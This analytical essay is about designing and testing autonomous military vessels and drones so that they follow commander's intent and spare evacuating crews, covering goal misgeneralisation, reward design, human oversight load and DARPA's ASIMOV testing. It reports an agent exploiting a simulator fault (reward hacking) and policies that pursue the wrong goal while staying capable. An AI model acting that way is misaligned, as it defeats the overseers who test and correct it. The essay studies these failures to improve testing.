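where $x_i$ is the new chunk's $i$-th action and $\bar{a}_i$ is the old chunk's action for the same moment. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for actions that fall due while the policy is still computing. It then fades, and is zero for the more distant actions, which stay free to respond to the new image. FreeBar nudges each pass so that, in the ideal case, $E$ shrinks at least in proportion to $(1-t)^\alpha$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 2$, no more than a quarter of the difference remains halfway through.

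In fast simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, the success rate fell from 91.5% with no delay to 49.0% with a delay of four steps. At that delay, real-time chunking, the earlier method for joining chunks, raised the success rate to 61.4%, and FreeBar raised it to 68.3% with much less computation.

This barrier keeps the new plan close to the old one. Despite its name, it doesn't enforce a safety rule, and Yu and colleagues don't claim the formal guarantee of a control barrier function. If the old chunk was an attack and the new image shows people climbing into boats, FreeBar pulls the start of the new chunk back towards the attack. A designer can still use it for smooth steering, as long as the safety check comes afterwards and the decision to fire stays outside the chunk.

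Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter checks each command against the arm's measured position immediately before the arm carries it out, which is the right point to check. But the policy doesn't account for a correction until it plans its next chunk of actions, so the rest of the current chunk is still based on the uncorrected commands. If the checker turns the patrol vessel away from the lifeboats, the remaining actions may steer it back. The vessel should discard them, hold fire, and keep to the checker's course until the policy has planned again from the vessel's new position.

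## How much of a commander's intent can be set down in advance?

A checker can block a forbidden shot, but it does nothing in a case that the rule leaves out. Suppose an enemy tug reaches the burning ship and starts towing it towards the shore while the crew is still climbing into the boats. Like the empty launch coming out from the shore, the tug isn't being evacuated, so "do not engage evacuating vessels" doesn't protect it. But the tug is taking a hostile ship out of the strait and a beaten crew towards land, both of which the commander wanted, so an officer who knew the order's purpose would leave it alone.

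If the tug turned and towed the ship towards the tanker's route, the same officer would have a reason to stop it, though probably not by sinking it with survivors alongside. The order doesn't cover either case. A rule links a condition to an action, and a programmer can write both down. Intent specifies only a result, so the subordinate has to predict which actions will achieve it and notice when the plan no longer will.

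According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, uncrewed systems still need a rigid mission plan and can't change their tasks for a new situation without explicit human input. The institute proposes giving them a version of commander's intent, which AI would turn into machine-readable tasks. This would matter most when jamming cuts the link to headquarters. But commanders' statements of intent may not be clear enough for this. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Captain Bill Shafley complains that intent in naval operations is "infrequently understandable, let alone actionable", because staff processes fill it with jargon.

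A supervisor may also be unable to tell whether a machine has understood the intent. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, imagine a system that reorders priorities across several levels of command as a campaign develops. Its output would look the same whether it was responding to new intelligence or had misread the commander's intent. If the patrol vessel broke off its patrol to follow the tug, its track would not show which was the reason.

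### Writing down the foreseen cases

A commander can make some judgements in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, technical specialists and simulation experts. They would slow down simulations of fast systems so that people could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones so that people stayed attentive. The signed directive would cover the system's capabilities, the conditions for using it, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, who is responsible for what, and the records the system must keep.

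Part of a directive for the patrol vessel might look like this:

| Foreseen case | Instruction |
|---|---|
| A tug tows the evacuating ship towards the shore | Leave both alone and report |
| A tug tows it towards the tanker's route | Hold fire, warn the tug by radio and call the commander |
| People are in the water and no other rescuer is near | Help them, unless this leaves the tanker undefended |
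| Anything else involving an evacuating ship | Hold fire and call the commander |

The third row resembles Devitt's case of an autonomous vessel that could help a stranded vessel carrying Australian citizens but might reveal its own position by doing so. Devitt holds commanders responsible for what their systems do and fail to do, so somebody has to settle such questions before the autonomous vessel sails.

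Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Extensive evidence shows that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations didn't cover. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it won't change its mind or depart from the authorised actions.

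That makes the machine more predictable but removes the discretion that Devitt considers part of command. Commanders must obey orders, but they may interpret them and depart from the plan when necessary. Devitt's example is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A directive can authorise departures from the plan, but only those that somebody anticipated. If nobody anticipated tugs, a tug falls under the last row of the table. The proposal is also untested, and Australia, Devitt's case study, has not committed to it.

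### Making priorities an input

Priorities apply even in cases that nobody has listed. A designer can give the policy several rewards and let the operator set their relative weights at run time. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid o, w)$, where $o$ is the observation and $w$ is a list of weights that add up to 1. Training maximises

$$J(\pi; w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n)\Big]$$

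for many different settings of $w$, so that one network learns a whole range of trade-offs. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) does this for a walking humanoid robot. One reward is for matching the commanded velocity and another is for moving with an outside push. An operator who wants the robot to give way when someone pushes it raises the second weight. *AMOR* (2025) also explores letting a higher-level policy choose the weights to suit the task.

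Suppose the patrol vessel has one reward for interception, with weight $w$, and one for the survival of beaten crews, with weight $1-w$. Sinking the tug scores 1 for interception and 0 for survival. Shadowing it scores 0.4 for interception and 1 for survival. The totals are $w$ for sinking it and $0.4w + (1-w) = 1 - 0.6w$ for shadowing it, so the policy should sink the tug when $w$ exceeds 0.625. Raising $w$ from 0.60 to 0.65 therefore changes the outcome from one where the crew lives to one where it probably dies, and few commanders could say which of those weights expresses their intent.

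A restraint on killing therefore shouldn't be one of the weights. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for a four-legged robot. The operator can change the balance between objectives while the robot runs, but the reward terms it needs to walk at all stay fixed. On the vessel, the operator could adjust the balance between speed, fuel and risk to the hull, while the prohibitions stayed fixed or went into a shield. The weights also cover only what the designers rewarded, so if no reward concerned beaten crews, no setting would protect them.

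### Learned commanders in wargames

A slower model could instead read the intent, look at the situation and issue orders to faster controllers. Military researchers have tried versions of this in wargame simulators, at first without language models.

In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) trained an "artificial commander" for TigerClaw, a scenario in which a US-style brigade crosses a dry riverbed and attacks an enemy force. They built one version in the video game StarCraft II and another in OpSim, a military planning simulator. The OpSim commander trained on 212,000 simulated battles. Over 100 test battles, it lost about 0.4 units on average, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. The enemy lost 8.4 units against the learned commander and 5.4 against the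 rule-based one. The learned commander fought only with its most lethal units, the armour and infantry companies with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept more vulnerable units out of the battle.

The complete OpSim reward was:

- +1 for an enemy unit destroyed and +0.5 for one damaged
- −1 for a friendly unit destroyed and −0.5 for one damaged
- −0.01 at every step for each kilometre from the goal.

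The StarCraft II version gave 10 points for crossing the riverbed and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and took away 10 for retreating across it and 10 for each friendly unit lost. Neither version had a term for civilians, surrender or evacuation, so destroying an enemy that had stopped fighting earned as many points as destroying one that was still shooting. Training therefore did not reward restraint, and the fall in losses is not evidence for or against it.

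The OpSim reward values also imply priorities that no commander had stated. At 10 kilometres from the goal, the penalty is 0.1 per step, so ten steps of delay lower the score as much as losing a friendly unit. Goecks and colleagues worried that such policies would sacrifice units for a higher final score, and found the penalties hard to balance. In early experiments, the agent also exploited a fault in the simulator to drive armour across impassable terrain. They suggested adding rewards based on the commander's intent, but someone would first have to express that intent in numbers.

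*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divided command among three levels. On a board of 20 by 20 hexagons, a commander network assigned each of its managers a 10-by-10 operating area. Each manager chose a 5-by-5 objective area within it, and the units then moved and fought there. The commander chose new operating areas every 40 phases of an 80-phase game.

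The full hierarchy averaged −949 points over 10,000 games, while a simple scripted agent with no hierarchy averaged +94. The best three-level version averaged −9 and used fixed scripts that put capturing cities first. The scoring helps explain these results. Control of the cities was worth up to 24 points per phase, or 1,920 over a whole game, while destroying an enemy unit was worth 100. Black suggests that decisions at different levels may have conflicted, and that tuning the parts separately may have hurt overall performance.

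An area is also a poor way to pass on intent, because it specifies where a subordinate should go but not why. Black's commander saw the board as a 5-by-5 summary in which each square summed the contents of 16 hexagons, so a tug and the ship it was towing could easily merge into one number. The simulator had no way to represent a beaten crew. A unit that fell below half strength disappeared from the board, and the other side received its remaining points.

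### Language models as commanders

A commander can at least state the purpose to a language model in words. *Adaptive Command* (2025) combines a language model with behaviour trees, which are scripted decision procedures, in StarCraft II. The player discusses strategy with the model by voice or text, and the trees carry out the tactics. Given the commander's purpose, a current model could probably infer that the tug should be left alone even if nobody had mentioned tugs, an inference that neither a directive nor a set of weights allows.

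*WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language model in a wargame and judged such models to be at an early stage in strategic reasoning, but models have improved so much since that this judgment is out of date. Checking their plans remains difficult. *IFPV* (2026) warns that when a language model judges a plan without a detailed simulation, its judgment may depend on how plausible the text sounds. *IFPV* instead tests plans against an opponent in a simulated world. A simulation can show whether a plan wins, but it must include beaten crews to show whether the plan spares them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is more relevant to restraint because it compares how well language models follow targeting law when acting for nations in a simulated conflict.

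The Pentagon has already moved beyond games, launching Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues point out that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than anything a formal check can prove. A checker could prove that an agent never ordered an attack outside a permitted area, but not that its orders served the commander's purpose.

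### Learning the wrong goal

Even if the designers reward the patrol vessel for letting beaten crews get ashore, the policy may learn something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

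The agent had kept its skill at avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy remains capable in a new setting but acts as if pursuing a different goal from the one that training rewarded. It can do more harm than incompetence because the policy applies its skill to the wrong goal. If every beaten crew in the vessel's training had been in small boats, the policy might have learned to spare small boats. It would then pass every test that used small boats, but might still attack the tug after the crew had climbed aboard.

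In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had given no information about whether colour or shape mattered. Much of a commander's intent is ambiguous in the same way, because orders and past examples may fit several purposes equally well until a new case separates them.

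More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area, so the 2% figure is not a general rule.

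*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimise its largest expected *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the score the policy gets. Suppose the tug appears in one training run in 10,000 and the policy loses a full point each time. The average loss is only 0.0001, which ordinary training can easily leave uncorrected, but minimax training counts the full point however rare the tug is. The paper proves that ordinary training is vulnerable when the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, and that approximately achieving the minimax objective avoids the problem. The vessel's trainers would still need a simulator that can produce the tug and a reward that scores the encounter as the commander would.

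An agent can also keep learning after training. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE learned to go for the coin while in the changed levels, without receiving any reward there. If a weapon's policy kept learning this way at sea, it would no longer be the policy that officials had tested and approved.

### When to hold fire and ask

The last row of the directive, "hold fire and call the commander", depends on the vessel detecting that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help improved its performance consistently. But when the requests were based on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

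A policy that has learned the wrong goal may therefore register no uncertainty when intervention is most needed, so the vessel should have a separate trigger that doesn't depend on the policy's confidence. Software could compare the scene with the cases in the directive and hold fire if, for example, an unlisted kind of vessel is alongside an evacuating ship. It would hold fire in the tug's case without having to identify the tug's purpose, but it needs a sensor that can detect the tow.

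Asking can also overload the officer who has to answer. If each vessel meets 200 ships in a six-hour patrol and asks about 10% of them, an officer supervising ten vessels would get 200 questions, or one every 108 seconds. Richard and colleagues warn that approval can become a formality under such a load, and that a high approval rate may mean either that the system is reliable or that people have stopped checking. They recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why.

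The vessel also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The US Army tells soldiers who can't reach their commander to act within the intent, but a machine that may have misread the intent should keep holding fire. An enemy could exploit that rule by jamming the radio and staging something strange near a warship. The commander can reduce that risk by authorizing the vessel in advance to block the warship's path or escort the tanker away, since neither requires shooting.

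### Can anyone judge a case before it arises?

Devitt starts from a 2012 argument by Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, that the person who verifies a target and starts an attack must have time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and be accountable. Devitt replies that people can't speed up careful reasoning, but they can do it earlier. They also feel responsible for delayed results, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. The Vincennes gives this view some support, since its captain had less than four minutes under fire and was wrong about the aircraft. A commander who had spent a week on simulated evacuations might well make better decisions about them than an officer with half a minute to decide.

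The opposing view is that time is only one of Asaro's conditions. Another is being well informed, and nobody can be well informed about a particular tug before it has left port. The ICRC therefore asks for human supervision and timely intervention while the weapon is in use. Sparrow's objection about surrender similarly rests on the fact that nobody has checked the particular ship. Devitt concedes part of this by quoting the Prussian general Moltke, who wrote that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

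Each side has the stronger case on different decisions. A commander can settle in advance how much military advantage to give up for the sake of a beaten crew, because that is a question of values and doesn't depend on what the tug does. But somebody has to judge at the time whether the tug is rescuing people or moving a warship's guns into range, because that depends entirely on what it does.

It is also safer to order restraint in advance than to grant permission in advance. If the commander orders the vessel to hold fire in every unforeseen case, some hostile ships will get away, and at worst the tanker may be lost. If the commander permits fire in unforeseen cases, the vessel may kill people whose situation nobody has considered. The medical precedent fits an order to hold fire much better than a permission to shoot. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could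 refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Those patients were deciding for themselves, whereas a commander who authorises an attack in advance is deciding for the people on the other ship.

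## How can one tell before use that an order will be obeyed?

A good record is weak evidence that a vessel will follow an order to spare evacuating ships. The vessel may never have encountered an evacuating ship, or it may spare them whether or not the order is in force.

### The same scene with and without the order

The basic test is the one that researchers use on robot arms, a matched pair of runs that differ in a single respect. For a standing order, testers need to vary both the order and the evacuation that triggers it, which makes four runs per scene. Suppose they do this for 100 scenes with a hostile ship in range. The table shows how often four imaginary policies might fire:

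| Policy | Evacuation, order on | Evacuation, order off | No evacuation, order on | No evacuation, order off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the order | 2 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| Ignores the order | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Spares evacuating ships anyway | 2 | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Stops fighting under the order | 2 | 90 | 3 | 90 |

Three of the four policies look equally good in the first column, which is all that many tests would measure. The third policy's restraint comes from its training, so the commander can't adjust it. The fourth spares evacuating ships but hardly fights while the order is in force, so a commander under pressure would probably withdraw the order.

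The two versions of the scene must differ only in whether the ship is being evacuated. If only one version has smoke, a policy that holds fire whenever it sees smoke will pass. A better comparison is a burning ship whose crew is fighting the fire, or one with a boarding party in the small boats. The evacuation should also begin at different moments, including just before the vessel would fire. In some runs, the order should arrive hours earlier.

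An order can cause some attacks even while reducing the total, so comparing totals can miss a serious fault. Suppose the vessel fires on evacuating ships in three scenes with the order and five without it. Those three may be among the five, or they may be scenes in which the vessel would have held fire without the order. In the second case, the order is causing attacks. This is a real possibility, since robots told to avoid an object have often seemed to target it. Testers can find such cases by comparing the runs of each scene with and without the order.

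*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing autonomous systems, includes a test in which a simulated drone was given the same search twice, with only the ranking of its targets changed. The drone made different choices and flew a different path. The priorities therefore affected its behaviour, but one pair of runs can't show how reliably they do so.

### What a clean record proves

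If a vessel attacks an evacuating ship with probability $p$ each time it meets one, the chance of no attacks in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the trials leave reasonably open:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a vessel completes 300 trials without a violation, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its violation rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the vessel commits one violation during testing, the testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

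Only trials in which the order applies count towards $n$. If one six-hour patrol in 50 met an evacuation, a vessel would need about 15,000 patrols to meet 300 evacuations, which is more than ten years at sea without a break. A commander can therefore learn almost nothing from ordinary service about whether a vessel will obey an order that seldom applies, so testers have to stage the evacuations, mostly in simulation.

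The trials also have to be independent and varied. Three hundred copies of one scene with the waves rearranged are closer to one trial than to 300. If the testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of evacuation, each kind gets 30, and 30 trials without a failure only limit the failure rate for that kind to about 10%. Testers have to start the count again after retraining the policy, because networks trained with the same code and data can behave very differently.

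### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find a rare fault. Testers can instead search for one by using what went wrong in each scenario to make the next harder or stranger. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes testing of this sort, in which software generates increasingly complex scenarios without a person judging each one.

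A search can show that a fault exists, but the share of failures it turns up is not a failure rate. Suppose thick smoke occurs in 2% of real evacuations. Testers run 500 smoky scenes and 500 clear ones, and the vessel attacks in 50 of the smoky scenes and none of the clear ones. It failed in 5% of the tests, but the estimate for real evacuations is

$$0.02 \times 10\% + 0.98 \times 0\% = 0.2\%$$

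The 500 clean runs in clear air are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% there, so the true figure could be several times higher than the estimate. The estimate also depends on the 2%, which nobody knows before a war. An enemy who discovered the weakness could make smoke much more common, so any fault a search finds is worth fixing, however rare it seems.

A search needs a way to measure which outcomes are worse, and Akay and colleagues try to derive the weights of different ethical measures automatically. They argue that a measure should get less weight if it varies little, as casualties do when they are high in every military scenario. That may help in choosing between plans, but a search for broken restraints should not give deaths less weight because they happen every time. Their first formula also conflicts with their reasoning. They want a low weight for a measure whose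 variance is similar for every course of action, but the formula uses entropy, which is highest in that case. For a prohibition, it is simpler to search for violations and near misses, measured for example by the shortest time between the first boat touching the water and a shot.

### Adding up the layers

A vessel with a detector, a policy and a shield can fail at each stage, and the stages matter unequally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 1,000 evacuating vessels:

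1. The detector fails to recognise 50 of them. The policy attacks 80% of those, which makes 40. The shield uses the same detector, so it lets all 40 attacks through.
2. The detector recognises the other 950. The policy would still attack 10%, or 95, but the shield stops 99% of those attacks, which leaves about one.

The total is 41 wrongful attacks. The next table shows what various improvements would achieve:

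| Change | Attacks on unrecognised vessels | Attacks on recognised vessels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Perfect shield | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Policy half as likely to attack recognised vessels | 40 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Recognition raised from 95% to 99% | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Perfecting the shield would save one vessel, while better recognition would save 32. The shield is still worth having, because without it there would be 135 attacks. But improving its logic won't remove the blind spots it shares with the policy.

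The developer in this example could truthfully report that the shield stops 99% of the shots it recognises as forbidden. However, it stopped 94 of the 135 shots that were actually forbidden, or about 70%. Testers should therefore count violations using the simulator's record of which ships were evacuating, never the vessel's log.

They can also locate the fault by running the scenes again with the detector's output replaced by the true answer. In the example, the total would fall from 41 to one. REBAR's simulator allows this swap and can degrade the true answers by a chosen amount. However, a detector tested on simulated smoke may do worse on real smoke. By the calculation above, four extra misses per 100 evacuations would add about 32 attacks per 1,000.

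### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The largest public attempt to test military systems for this kind of restraint is a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out two 12-month phases of work to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to operate in it. ASIMOV builds no weapons. DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

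Contractors start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle down into *observables*, things that software can record during a simulated mission. Systems under test must have "test ports" that expose their intermediate reasoning as well as their final decisions. The results feed into Autonomy Readiness Levels, modelled on the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

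DARPA calls adherence to commander's intent a key facet of the programme. Its call for proposals lists intent and rules of engagement (ROE) as single entries among possible observables, alongside simpler ones such as a no-strike list. Contractors can also make a scenario harder by changing the ROE, which comes close to a matched pair. But the call gives no method for observing whether a system has followed an intent. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, is a DARPA-funded plan written partly at Lockheed Martin. It proposes a number for legal compliance and optional letters for conduct beyond what the law requires. The plan includes intent among the values to be tested but doesn't give it a separate number or letter.

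The programme's numerical targets apply to the benchmark, not to weapons. By the end of the second phase, the benchmark should be able to assess 95% of the scenarios and systems put to it and return the correct level in 95% of trials, up from 68% in the first phase. DARPA also chose to study how weapons reason about difficult situations rather than how well they recognise objects. Separating the two is reasonable, but 40 of the 41 attacks in the example above come from object recognition, which the programme does not study.

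DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists aims but no results, and no programme-wide findings were public by early December 2026. The closest to a result is REBAR, from May 2026. The REBAR paper doesn't name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, and several of the researchers are at Kitware, which has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. The simulator used in REBAR comes from another company in the programme, Duality AI (2025).

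Diller and colleagues tested a drone that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marks them. They broke the five principles down into 135 observables and ran 215 simulated set-ups, varying factors such as the density and closeness of civilians. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in set-ups rated as easy, and the researchers concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

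A test of mission success alone would have missed this. It isn't clear, though, that the drone disobeyed an order. Its listed conditions for engaging a target cover detection confidence, number of viewpoints and label consistency, but not bystanders, so it may never have been given an order about them. Running the same set-ups with such an order added would show whether the drone obeys it.

REBAR's scores also need careful reading, because failing an easy test can raise them. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a group's score is the lowest difficulty among the observables the system passed. In the paper's example, a system passes three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30. In a second run it fails the easiest one and scores 50. The failure appears only in a second figure, "confidence", which falls from 100% to about 67%. This is the share of observables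 passed, not confidence in the statistical sense, so a single clean run counts as 100%. For a restraint, a commander should look at the share passed and the number of trials before looking at the score.

### Legal review when the orders can change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (quoted in SIPRI, 2017). The article sets no acceptable error rate, so reviewers must decide for themselves whether 300 trials without an error are enough.

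The guidance in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* calls for a review when a state modifies an existing weapon in a way that alters its function. It also holds that a weapon's legality depends partly on how forces expect to use it. Standing orders are part of that use. Suppose reviewers approved the patrol vessel because the order to spare evacuating ships made up for a detector that often misses people in the water. The commander may lawfully cancel the order, since it protects ships more than the law requires, but the vessel might then fail a review.

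Reviewers could test every combination of orders in advance if the list were short. With ten on/off orders, 300 clean trials of each of the 1,024 combinations would take about 307,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. If the vessel accepts orders in free wording, reviewers have no list to test.

Software updates raise the same problem. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* describes a scenario where an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors stop recognising them, and the other side has to update its targeting software within hours. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* argues that an update which changes how a system selects or engages targets can make it a new weapon in law. A typed order may alter which ships the vessel attacks as much as retraining would, even if it changes no software.

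*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version from June 2026. The December wording would cover a new order only if an order counts as a modification. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports a complaint that the draft recommends legal reviews when it should require them, and a concern that AI systems change continuously.

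If every new order needed a full review, commanders could no longer tighten ROE in a day. Instead, they could have the range of permitted orders reviewed beforehand and rerun a stored set of matched pairs whenever an order or the software changes. If each run lasts five minutes and 100 copies of the simulator work in parallel, 3,000 runs take two and a half hours. No violations in those runs would indicate a violation rate below about 0.1% in the simulated scenes. An order that forbids more can take effect at once through the shield while the tests run, but one that permits more should wait for the results, and also for a lawyer's review if it falls outside the reviewed range.
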